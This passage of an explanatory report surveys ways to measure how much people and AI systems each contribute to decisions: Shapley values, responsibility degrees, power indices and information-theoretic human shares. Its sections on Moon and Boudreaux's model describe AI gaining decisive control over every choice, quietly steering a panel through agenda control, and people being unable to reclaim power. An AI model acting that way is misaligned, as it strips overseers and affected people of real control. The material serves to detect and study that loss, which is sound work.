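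In real data, too, variables can rank differently for prediction and for causation. Georgiades and Varnava reanalysed a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Of 15 personal characteristics, having exactly one dependant ranked 13th for predicting how long someone stayed unemployed, but second for explaining why the bonus affected some people more than others. The causal ranking may be fragile, because when they repeated the analysis with five different random splits of the data, the estimated effect on a typical person averaged about twice the figure in the main run.

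Until recently, do-Shapley values were practical only for small problems, because each coalition needed its own formula and statistical models. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model on the data and use it to simulate every intervention. They also skip redundant coalitions. If A affects the outcome only through B, setting A makes no difference once an intervention has set B. In their larger random networks, this shortcut removed about 90% of the coalitions when each possible link had a 10% chance of existing. A run with 100 variables and 1,000 sampled orders took 21 minutes. The method assumes that researchers already know which variables affect which, and a wrong network gives wrong values.

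Even with the right network, a do-Shapley value can be surprising. Suppose the AI recommends refusing an application, the officer signs whatever the AI recommends, and the signature decides the outcome. If the office normally refuses 30% of applications, setting either the recommendation or the signature to "refuse" raises the chance of refusal from 30% to 100%. Because either intervention is enough by itself, the AI and the officer each get half of the 70-point increase, or 35 percentage points, even though the officer adds nothing to the AI's judgement.

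### Intrinsic causal contribution

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, propose a measure that would assign this officer zero contribution. They illustrate it with three trains, where a delay to train A holds up train B, which holds up train C. C would have been less late if B had arrived on time, but some of B's delay came from A, so B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay that B itself added.

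To calculate it, they write each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for whatever the variable adds that its causes do not determine. Substituting these functions into each other expresses the final outcome Y entirely in terms of noise. Let T be a set of variables whose noise is already known. The intrinsic causal contribution of variable j is then the uncertainty that learning its noise removes:

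ICC(j | T) = ψ(Y | noise of T) − ψ(Y | noise of T and j).

The function ψ measures the remaining uncertainty as variance or entropy. The result depends on which noise terms are already known, so Janzing and colleagues average it over all orders of the noise terms with the Shapley formula.

Under this measure, an officer gets credit only for the noise they add to a decision, so their judgement can go uncredited. An officer who copies the AI adds no noise, so the AI gets all the credit. The same is true of an officer who applies a strict and sensible rule to the application and the AI's output, because the decision then follows with certainty from those two inputs, even though a different officer might have decided differently.

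The split also depends on which variables the model includes. In another example from the paper, three authors write a document in turn, each adding a section. A reader who doesn't know about the first author will credit the second with two sections. Likewise, a study that leaves out the developer who set the AI's refusal threshold will credit the AI with the developer's contribution.

Janzing and colleagues do not think their measure should replace the others. The last author contributed one section but could have changed all three. What someone could have changed is the right thing to measure for some purposes, such as deciding who should have caught an error in the first section. But an economist explaining a bank's revenue would normally leave out the driver of its money van, even though the driver could have a large effect on that revenue by stealing the money.

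### Sequences of human and AI decisions

People and AI systems often act in turn over a long period, each responding to the other. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide up the effect of one action in such a sequence in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round an AI recommends a treatment, which goes ahead unless the clinician overrides it. In one simulated case the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment eventually failed. The researchers ask what would have happened if the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

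The calculation begins with the total counterfactual effect. The simulation keeps the random factors of the original case fixed, as far as they can be inferred from the record, changes the treatment at step 10, and lets the clinician, the AI and the patient's condition all respond. Treatment succeeds in the simulation with a probability of 82%. It failed in the original case, so the total effect is 0.82.

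The next part of the effect passes through the agents, the clinician and the AI. The simulated patient gets ventilation at step 10, but from then on the clinician and the AI act as they would have after vasopressors. The resulting probability of success, about 0.374, is the total agent-specific effect.

The rest of the effect passes through the patient's state. Triantafyllou and colleagues define the reverse state-specific effect as the change from undoing the new treatment's influence on the patient while keeping the new later actions. Undoing it lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.374, a change of −0.446. The total effect is the agents' part minus this reverse effect:

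0.82 = 0.374 − (−0.446).

So 45.6% of the effect runs through the later responses of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% through the patient's state. This split could be different if the patient's state changed first. Here the agents' responses change first, and any effect that needs both changes counts towards the patient's state. Dividing the permit office's improvement in the same way, with the AI joining first, would credit the AI with 30 decisions and the officer with the remaining 10.

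The next step uses the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. This requires a measure of what each one's responses would achieve alone. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) had introduced such a measure. For the clinician, the simulation gives ventilation at step 10, has the AI repeat its actual actions and has the clinician act as if vasopressors had been given and everyone had responded to that change. The simulation for the AI swaps the roles. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the two separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley value removes the discrepancy by averaging each one's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added.

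In the example, the AI's responses account for 26.5% of the total effect, which implies 19.1% for the clinician's own responses. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that this split could help in assigning blame. A clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI could not have predicted its responses, so the AI's share would be subtracted and the clinician would bear the remaining 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10.

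The final stage divides the patient's part of the effect among the later time steps, in proportion to their intrinsic causal contributions. The time steps have a natural order, so the method doesn't need to average over orders. Knowing what would have happened at step 13 removes nearly all the uncertainty about this part of the effect, so step 13 gets nearly all the credit. An investigator can use this result to decide which moment to look at most closely, but the patient's condition did not necessarily change most at that moment.

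As the simulated clinician came to trust the AI more, the clinician's share of the agents' part fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. A measure of lost human influence should behave this way, but the result depends on the rule that the AI's treatment goes ahead unless someone stops it. In a second experiment, a language model instructed two other AI agents that moved objects around a grid. When one agent picked up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but it got no credit for the effect because it could not move anything itself. If an officer has to sign every decision, an AI that only gives advice would get zero for the same reason, and an officer who always followed it would get everything. The same passive officer would get zero if the AI's decisions took effect unless the officer objected.

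### Assumptions about the same luck

All these figures depend on what would have happened to the same patient, with the same luck, under another treatment. Nobody can observe that. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the noise terms of different variables are independent, and also that the model satisfies a condition called noise monotonicity. This requires a ranking of each variable's possible values such that, if noise u₁ is less than noise u₂,

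f(causes, u₁) ≤ f(causes, u₂)

whatever the values of the causes. In other words, better luck under one treatment cannot be worse luck under another. The condition rules out, for example, a pair of patients in the same recorded condition of whom one would recover only with ventilation and the other only with vasopressors.

Some pairs of patients may well be like that. But noise monotonicity restricts only the counterfactuals, so any pattern of observed outcomes is compatible with some model that satisfies it, and the data cannot refute the assumption.

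The permit office shows how much such an assumption can matter. From its totals, the share of correct decisions that needed the AI could be anywhere from 22% to 33%. Under noise monotonicity, the share is 22%, because the AI never spoils a decision the officer would have got right. Li and colleagues instead assume that outcomes under different actions are independent draws. If the 100 applications look alike on paper, the share is then 30%, the same as the officer's error rate without the AI. Both assumptions are fully consistent with the records. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions of this kind often fail in practice and suggest using bounds instead of single figures. For the permit office, that means reporting the full range of 22% to 33%.

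### Objections and replies

The number of coalitions doubles with each additional player. Three players form 8 coalitions, counting the empty one, and 30 players form more than a billion. Researchers usually evaluate only a sample of them, and Triantafyllou and colleagues cite a method whose number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of players. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, group the coalitions that must have the same value, given the causal network. Their exact calculation takes time proportional to the number of groups, which for n variables ranges from about n to 2ⁿ. They also prove that if the network and the data are enough to identify the effect of intervening on each variable separately, they are enough to identify the effect of intervening on every coalition.

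These results largely answer the objection for problems with a few dozen variables. An analyst studying a social media platform with millions of users would still have to combine the users into groups, and the choice of groups affects the shares.

A harder problem is that some coalitions could never exist. With "people" and "AI" as the two players in a national economy, the formula requires the output of an economy with AI and no people, which nobody has observed. Suppose the permit office's AI can't work without an officer to scan the documents. If the office counts the AI alone as adding nothing, the AI adds 0 when it joins first and 20 when it joins second, so its value is the average, 10. A variant called the asymmetric Shapley value leaves out orders that contradict the direction of causation. If the office likewise leaves out the order in which the AI joins first, the AI's value is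 20. The AI's share of the improvement is therefore 25% or 50%, depending on whether the office includes that order.

Owen and Prieur point out that Shapley effects for variance remain well defined when some combinations never occur, because they use only the combinations that do. But they then rely on observed correlations, which can give credit to an AI that had no effect. Calculating the missing values from a causal model avoids that problem, but the model has to be right about conditions very different from any in the data. Georgiades and Varnava therefore require adequate data on the relevant combinations for their scores to be meaningful.

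The most fundamental objection is that the axioms are principles of fair division, not facts about causes. Other rules, including some voting-power indices, weight the coalitions differently. Li and colleagues reply that their values satisfy causal criteria, such as giving credit only to actions that affected the outcome, and more credit to those that affected it more. But splits other than the Shapley value's also meet those two criteria, such as crediting the AI with 30 decisions and the officer with 10.

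The choice of rule matters only when causes interact. If each player adds the same amount to every coalition, it adds that amount in every order, so its share is not in dispute. In simulations by Georgiades and Varnava, when effects were additive, scores based on coalitions were no more accurate than scores from changing one action at a time. When interactions were strong, they were clearly more accurate. But accuracy here meant closeness to the true Shapley value, so the simulations cannot show that the Shapley value is the right way to divide an interaction.

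A study can report the interaction separately instead of imposing one division, and Witter and colleagues show how to adapt their method to calculate such interactions. For the permit office, the study would report 30 for the AI alone, 20 for the officer alone and −10 for their interaction. Readers who accept Shapley's axioms can convert these figures into 25 for the AI and 15 for the officer, and others can apply a different rule.

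## Counting who can decide: pivotal votes and decisive coalitions

Many decisions, such as whether to grant a permit, produce no total to divide among the people and AI systems involved. Researchers can still ask which of those people or systems could have changed the result. A voter is pivotal if changing that voter's vote alone would have changed the result.

### Degree of responsibility

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no voter is pivotal, which seems to imply that nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this conclusion by measuring how close each voter was to being pivotal. They define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

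1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent pivotal. In a 6–5 vote, everyone on the winning side is already pivotal, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result. N is therefore 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of zero.

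These degrees are not shares, because they add up to 6 for the 6–5 vote and to about 1.8 for the 11–0 vote. But they can assign credit where counterfactual impact is zero. When the permit office's AI drafts a refusal and an officer who would have refused anyway signs it, neither is pivotal if either one's view was enough for a refusal. Each would have been pivotal if the other had favoured approval, so each has a degree of 1/2.

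The degree of responsibility depends on which hypothetical scenarios the analyst allows. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, two children with perfect aim throw rocks at a bottle, and the first rock to arrive shatters it. The child who threw that rock has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the analyst can suppose that the other rock missed the bottle. If perfect aim rules that out, the analyst has to suppose that the other child never threw, and the degree falls to 1/2.

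Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, while all ten have a blame of 1/10. An officer with no reason to doubt an AI's advice could be fully responsible for a wrong refusal and bear little blame. A court might instead ask what the officer should have known.

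The formula fits ordinary judgements of responsibility fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The formula predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual test or the size of each player's error. But it leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to each agent, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgements.

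### Power indices

The degree of responsibility depends on how people voted, whereas power indices measure the influence the voting rules give each member before anyone votes. The Banzhaf index is the fraction of all combinations of the other members' votes in which a given member is pivotal. On a five-member panel that decides by majority, the other four can vote in 16 ways, and six of those are 2–2 ties, which the remaining member's vote would break. Each member's index is therefore 6/16, or 37.5%.

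The Shapley–Shubik index applies the Shapley value to voting. Each member's index is the fraction of possible joining orders in which that member turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each member of the five-member panel scores 20%. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains that the two indices differ because the Banzhaf index weights all coalitions equally and the Shapley–Shubik index does not. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) points out that Banzhaf scores need not add up to 100%. The panel's scores add up to 187.5%, though analysts often rescale them to 100%.

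The two indices can disagree greatly about a large bloc of votes. For example, one AI model might cast 20% of the votes at a shareholder meeting on behalf of its clients, while a huge number of small shareholders cast the rest. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, gives a formula for the Shapley–Shubik index in this situation. With a 50% threshold, a bloc with a fraction w of the votes has an index of w/(1 − w), which is 25% here. The Banzhaf index is close to 100% because it treats the small shareholders' votes as independent coin tosses, which nearly cancel out, so the bloc almost always settles the result.

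The IMF study cites research by Leech showing that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the influence of the largest member in bodies like this. The Banzhaf figure could still be too high for the AI model, because shareholders respond to the same news and so do not vote independently, as the index assumes they do.

### Responsibility when outcomes are uncertain

Under a voting rule, the votes determine the result, but many actions only make an outcome more likely. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends responsibility attribution to such cases. In its main example, two autonomous vehicles approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance.

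For each coalition of vehicles, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash if its members act as they did and every other vehicle does its best to prevent a crash. If both vehicles fail to brake, as they did, the probability is 1. If only the first fails to brake, it is 0.6, the chance that the second slides when it brakes. If only the second fails to brake, it is 0.2. If both brake, it is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. The Shapley formula then gives the first vehicle a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24, for a total of 0.88. Neither vehicle is responsible for the remaining 0.12, because that risk would exist even if both braked.

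The first vehicle gets more because it was better able to prevent the crash. If the second had no working brakes, the same calculation would give 0.8 to the first and nothing to the second. It would likewise assign no responsibility to an officer who had lost the skill to catch an AI's errors. This accurately describes who could have prevented the error, but using it to assign blame would reward an office for letting its staff's skills decline.

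Mu and Najib's algorithm needs relatively little computer memory, but it goes through every coalition, so it is slow when there are many agents.

### Moon and Boudreaux's model

A count of pivotal individuals does not show which groups can act together, or whether any of those groups could decide without AI. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) address this in a RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement settles a choice whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any one member. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls a decisive coalition with only one member a dictator.

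Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They expect AI to reduce human agency in three ways. Human disenfranchisement means fewer people take part in decisions. AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain decision-making power and so become members of decisive coalitions. AI agenda control means AI systems shape which options people get to choose from.

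The model has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Until then, different groups may control different choices, or one majority may be able to reverse another's decisions. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from a terminal state controlled by AI. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

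The formal condition can hold even when AI is not in control. For example, five people who decide everything by unanimous vote also form a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. An observer has to know who is in the coalition to tell this group from an AI dictatorship.

### Three versions of a five-member panel

Now suppose a five-member panel decides permits by majority vote. In the first version, all the members are human. In the second, copies of one AI model hold three of the seats. In the third, all the members are human, but an AI chooses which two of ten possible options they vote on.

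| Panel | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Size of each | Human share of places in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 16 | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| Two people and three AI copies, counted separately | 16 | 10 | 3 | 40% |
| Two people and three AI copies, counted as one member | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Five people, with an AI choosing the options | 16 | 10 | 3 | 100% |

With five human members, any three can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI takes three of the seats, the number and size of these coalitions stay the same, and only their composition changes. The three AI members can then decide without any person, but the composition may still look reassuring because nine of the ten coalitions include at least one person.

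But copies of the same model that read the same file will usually vote the same way. If they always do, the model is in effect one member with three votes. It forms a minimal coalition by itself and is decisive for every choice, and the panel has reached the terminal state. The other measures also change. When all five members refuse a permit, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 if the copies can vote separately. If the copies can only vote together, the model's degree is 1 and each person's is zero. The AI's combined Shapley–Shubik index rises from 60% to 100%.

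How to count the copies depends partly on how often they disagree, which a researcher could measure by giving them the same files. If they all agree on 95 applications out of 100, the two people can affect at most the other five.

Disenfranchisement would instead make the minimal coalitions smaller while leaving them entirely human. If the panel lost two of its five human members and nobody replaced them, there would be three minimal coalitions of two people each. The same would happen if the city cut the panel to save money without using any AI, so the metrics can show that fewer people hold power but not that AI was the cause.

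### Agenda control

Counting votes gives the same result whether an AI chooses the panel's agenda or there is no AI, because in both cases any three members can decide between the options in front of them. The AI's power comes from choosing which of the 45 possible pairs of options the panel votes on.

If the AI knows how each member ranks all ten options, and the members vote honestly and have no ties in their rankings, it can get the panel to choose any one of at least nine of the ten options without casting a vote. It does this by pairing the option it wants with one that a majority likes less. This fails only for an option that would lose to all nine others, and there can be at most one of those, since two such options would each have to lose to the other.

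*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) captures this better with the concept of an agent's menu, the set of outcomes the agent could bring about given what everyone else does. When there are only two outcomes, an agent is pivotal exactly when both are on its menu. The AI's menu here has at least nine outcomes, while each panel member's has at most two once the AI has picked the pair.

A broader definition of decisiveness would detect some of the AI's power. The panel adopts any given one of the ten options only if the AI lists it and three members vote for it, so each minimal coalition would consist of the AI and three panel members. This shows that the AI has a veto, but humans would still hold 75% of the places in these coalitions, even though the AI could steer the panel to almost any result.

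Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people would not know about the options the AI had left out. One way to detect it would be to have a human clerk draw up a separate shortlist for each case in a random sample. Clerks also influence decisions through the shortlists they write, so the clerk's list is a more realistic baseline than a panel's review of every option.

### Advice that people always follow

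An AI adviser can have as much power as a voting member. If three people on the all-human panel of five always follow the same AI's advice, the panel will decide exactly as it would if three copies of that AI held their seats. Moon and Boudreaux's model can cover this case, since Boudreaux describes AI enfranchisement as AI systems "effectively" becoming members of the deciding group. But an analyst would first have to establish that the three people were following the advice and not just agreeing with it.

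In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. A low override rate is hard to interpret by itself. An officer who accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations may be signing them unread, or may have checked every file and reached the same conclusions.

Randomising the advice separates these possibilities. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Without the specialists' knowledge, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of four analytical decisions and for the final recommendation. The specialists agreed with the agent 86% of the time on the analytical decisions, compared with about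 half the time if they had ignored it.

The agent's preference for an option therefore raised the chance that a specialist would choose it by 72 percentage points, from 14% to 86%. Assuming nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, 72% of the decisions would have been different if the agent had favoured the other option. Yet each specialist was formally free to make every decision, so counting decisive coalitions would have put the human share at 100%.

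The specialists' own accounts would not have corrected that figure. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 points, which could have been due to chance. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation earlier, through the four analytical decisions. Its assigned preferences for those decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. As with agenda control, a person can make the last decision freely after the AI has settled most of what that decision depends on. The experiment covered only questions with two defensible answers, so it does not show that specialists would follow clearly wrong advice.

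### Identifying coalitions in real institutions

Official records usually show which coalition won, but not which others could have won. For a court or parliament, one can work out the others from the written voting rules. In many other institutions, which coalitions could decide the outcome depends on how far ahead one looks. An officer and an AI may settle a permit application today, but an appeals board could reverse them next month and legislators could change the law next year. A study therefore has to choose a time horizon and check that the later safeguards work in practice, because an appeals board that sends every file back to the same AI no longer provides a separate human decision.

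Informal influence complicates the comparison with the past. A respected clerk or a major donor may have controlled a committee's decisions before it used AI, even though a voting list would have shown broad human participation then too. Replacing the clerk with an AI adviser might therefore transfer one person's influence to a machine without reducing the members' influence.

Some outcomes have no decisive coalition. A year's GDP growth and the articles a population reads result from millions of separate choices, and no group settles them by agreeing. Coalition measures are better suited to boards, agencies, courts and armed forces, where an identifiable group makes the decisions.

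Even there, the clearest evidence of who is decisive comes from disagreements, when an observer can see whether the people or the AI prevail. Disagreements will be rare if staff have stopped questioning the AI. An institution could create some by randomly varying the AI's advice, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did, or by requiring staff to decide a sample of cases before they see the advice.

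## Measuring the human share with information theory

An office that records both the AI's advice and the final decisions can calculate how well the advice predicts the decisions. Information theory expresses this in bits, starting with entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, and p(x) is the probability of x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has 0 bits.

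Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in the next room and calls out the result, but gets it wrong 10% of the time. A listener who hears the call is 90% sure of the result, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. This remainder is the conditional entropy H(X | Y), where X is the toss and Y is the call. The mutual information is the uncertainty that the call removes:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

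A call that was wrong half the time would remove no uncertainty, but one that was always wrong would remove the full bit, because the listener could reverse it.

### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use these quantities to measure how much people contribute when they work with automated systems. They define the human share of a decision Z as

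Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where Y stands for all the automation's variables: the data it collected, its analysis and the action it selected. The numerator is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once all of these are known. In the model, only the human can be the source of that uncertainty. The share is 1 if the decision is independent of the automation and 0 if the automation's variables fully determine it.

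Suppose the permit office's AI recommends approval for half of all applications, and the officer overrules approvals and refusals equally often. If the recommendation is the only automation variable, the calculation is the same as for the coin. If the final decision differs from the advice 10% of the time, the human share is 0.47. If it differs 1% of the time, the share is 0.08. An officer who overrules one recommendation in ten gets a share of nearly half, rather than a tenth, because someone who knows only the advice can't predict which recommendations the officer will overrule.

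The formula also doesn't measure whether the decisions are right. Suppose a newer AI is right on 90% of applications, with its mistakes split evenly between approvals and refusals. An officer who overrules exactly the mistaken 10% gets every decision right, while one who overrules a random 10% gets 82% right, which is worse than the AI alone. Both have a human share of 0.47. An officer who always follows the AI and one who always does the opposite both have a human share of zero, because in each case the AI's advice perfectly predicts the decision.

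Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, add a separate score for how reasonable an action was. They calculate the expected benefit U of each option, given what the person knew at the time, and define

reasonability = e^(U(chosen) − U(best)).

The best option scores 1, and an option that is one unit worse scores 0.37. These scores depend on the units used, so doubling all the benefits would lower the second score to 0.14.

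The same paper offers a measure for single events, where there is no record to estimate entropies from. It starts from the probabilities a rational person would assign after combining their own information with the system's. The closer these are to the probabilities based on the person's information alone, relative to those based on the system's alone, the larger the human share.

### Who gets credit for agreement

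When the officer overrules 1% of recommendations, the human share is 8%, but the AI is not necessarily responsible for the other 92%, which is agreement between the two. The officer signs every decision, so knowing the officer's choice is enough to know the outcome, and reversing the roles in the formula gives the AI a unique share of zero. As with information shares in financial markets, the split depends on which is ranked first. Ranking the AI first leaves the officer with 8%, ranking the officer first gives the officer 100%, and averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives the officer 54%.

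Like a low override rate, a low share doesn't show that the officer follows the advice. An officer who decides every case before seeing the advice, and agrees with the AI 99% of the time, also has a share of 0.08. The share is zero for an officer who never looks at the advice but applies a fixed rule to files that the AI has also processed, as it is under intrinsic causal contribution. Douer and Meyer accurately call their measure the *unique* human contribution.

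### Low shares for people in the loop

Douer and Meyer apply their model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. The operator and the automation each observe a different noisy feature of the object. Each one's sensitivity is the distance between its average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator knows how reliable the automation is and combines both sources of information optimally.

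If the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and both weigh the costs of errors in the same way, the human share is below 20%. If it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero, even though the operator makes every final decision. In the model, which ignores time pressure, it also makes no difference whether the operator has to authorise each attack or only has the chance to stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping humans in the loop doesn't ensure that they have much effect on the outcome.

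The human share can also rise because the automation is poorly suited to its user. A rational operator relies less on a system whose designers had very different priorities from the operator's, even if the system is much more sensitive than the operator. When the automation is three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share is under 10% if the two have similar thresholds for calling something a target, and 40% to 50% if their thresholds are very different.

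These results describe an ideal operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares real people with that ideal in two experiments with students at Tel Aviv University. In the first, 60 students played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green signal showed an automated system's verdict. The researchers controlled the students' sensitivity by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Each student did 100 trials with a weak system and 100 with a strong one, with the first 50 of each mainly for practice.

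In the second experiment, 30 students worked on the harder version of the task with two strong systems. One system was overcautious and flagged many good items as defective.

| Experiment | Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| First | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| First | 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
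| First | 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |
| Second | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 43% |
| Second | 1 | 2.3 (overcautious) | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.98. But a correlation can be high even when the levels differ greatly. Students with low sensitivity who used a strong system had almost four times the predicted share. They overestimated their own ability. In the first experiment, their decisions had a combined sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so their extra influence made the decisions worse than if they had followed the system's signal every time.

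The students also rated their own contribution, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. The causal inference specialists' accounts matched the AI's actual influence on them much less closely. But the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, and people who decide real cases seldom get such prompt feedback. Even with this feedback, the students' ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much they had actually contributed.

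*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a dairy where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is right 99.975% of the time. Inspecting an empty tank costs about 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a tank that still contains milk costs about 5,040. Operators estimated that, 90% of the time, they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. Even when an operator believes that a tank still has milk in it, the probability that it is empty after an alert is 99.8%. The cheapest policy is therefore to always obey the alert, which makes the human share zero, though other people may judge the operator more harshly.

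Douer and colleagues described to five employees a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator in the group assigned the operator in the case little responsibility, while the shift supervisor and two managers held the operator fully responsible. Five people are too few to support a general conclusion, as the researchers acknowledge. The supervisor's reason was that the operator could have called to ask. A human share of zero doesn't contradict this, because the share measures what the operator contributed, not what the operator could have done.

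### Changing behaviour and small samples

To calculate a human share, an analyst has to know the relevant probabilities or estimate them from past decisions. The ResQu model also assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that these probabilities stay the same over time, and ergodic, meaning that a long enough record will reveal them.

An officer who gradually stops questioning the AI violates the first assumption. Suppose the officer overrules 19% of recommendations in the first half of the year and 1% in the second. The rate for the whole year is 10%, which gives a human share of 0.47, but the share for the second half is only 0.08. To detect this kind of change, a study of gradual disempowerment would have to calculate the share separately for each period, as Douer and Meyer suggest for systems that change.

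Short periods create a different problem because the estimate can vary a lot by chance. With a true override rate of 1%, a week of 100 applications could easily include no overrides, one or two, and the estimated share would then be 0, 0.08 or 0.14.

### The human share of a text

A similar calculation works for writing. A language model can assign a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words or word fragments. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use this to measure how much of a text's information came from the prompt. The self-information of a text y is −log₂ p(y), so a less probable text contains more information. With I(y) for the self-information without the prompt x and I(y | x) for the self-information with it, the human contribution is

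φ = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y).

The human share of a text is the mutual information between the specific prompt and that text, divided by the text's total information. For example, if a model would produce a certain letter with a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ without a prompt and 2⁻¹⁵⁰ with one, the letter contains 200 bits of information. The prompt accounts for 50 of them, so the human share is 25%.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had language models polish the full text or write a new one from a summary, a title or just a subject (poems had no subject level). The measured human contribution fell in every domain as the input became less informative.

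The researchers also compared the measure with human judgements of which of two texts involved more human contribution. The measure matched the human judgements on 95.93% of 1,500 pairs. But the test included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements were over pairs that differed by less than 0.2. Agreement would probably have been lower if the test had included closer pairs.

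Many commercial chatbots don't reveal their probabilities, but using a different model's probabilities preserved the expected order. Xie and colleagues also extend the method to texts whose prompt is unknown. They assume that the prompt made the text reasonably likely, which puts an upper limit on I(y | x). A person must have supplied at least as much information as the text contains beyond that limit. These estimates agreed with the human judgements on 92.87% of the same pairs.

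The limit is an empirical choice, and some estimates fall below zero, which the researchers interpret as little or no necessary human contribution. A low estimate does not show that an AI wrote the text. A person who writes a conventional letter without help could also get one, because a model could easily have produced the same letter.

Even when the prompt is known, the measure doesn't account for who wrote it. In the test set, GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries that counted as human input. Someone who pastes one chatbot's draft into another and asks for light editing would also get a high human share. The formula also doesn't count choosing among drafts or editing the result, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge can be significant creative work.

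The measure also doesn't depend on what the text causes. Suppose a permit officer tells an AI to write a refusal, and the letter contains 200 bits. The choice between approval and refusal accounts for at most one of those bits, or 0.5% of the letter, even though it matters most to the applicant.

### Empowerment and POWER

The human shares so far measure influence that people have exercised. Empowerment measures the influence available to them, whether or not they use it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. Formally, empowerment is the channel capacity between an agent's actions A and what its sensors later register, S′:

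empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two simplest cases. If actions have no effect, empowerment is zero. If the agent can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable states, it is log₂N bits.

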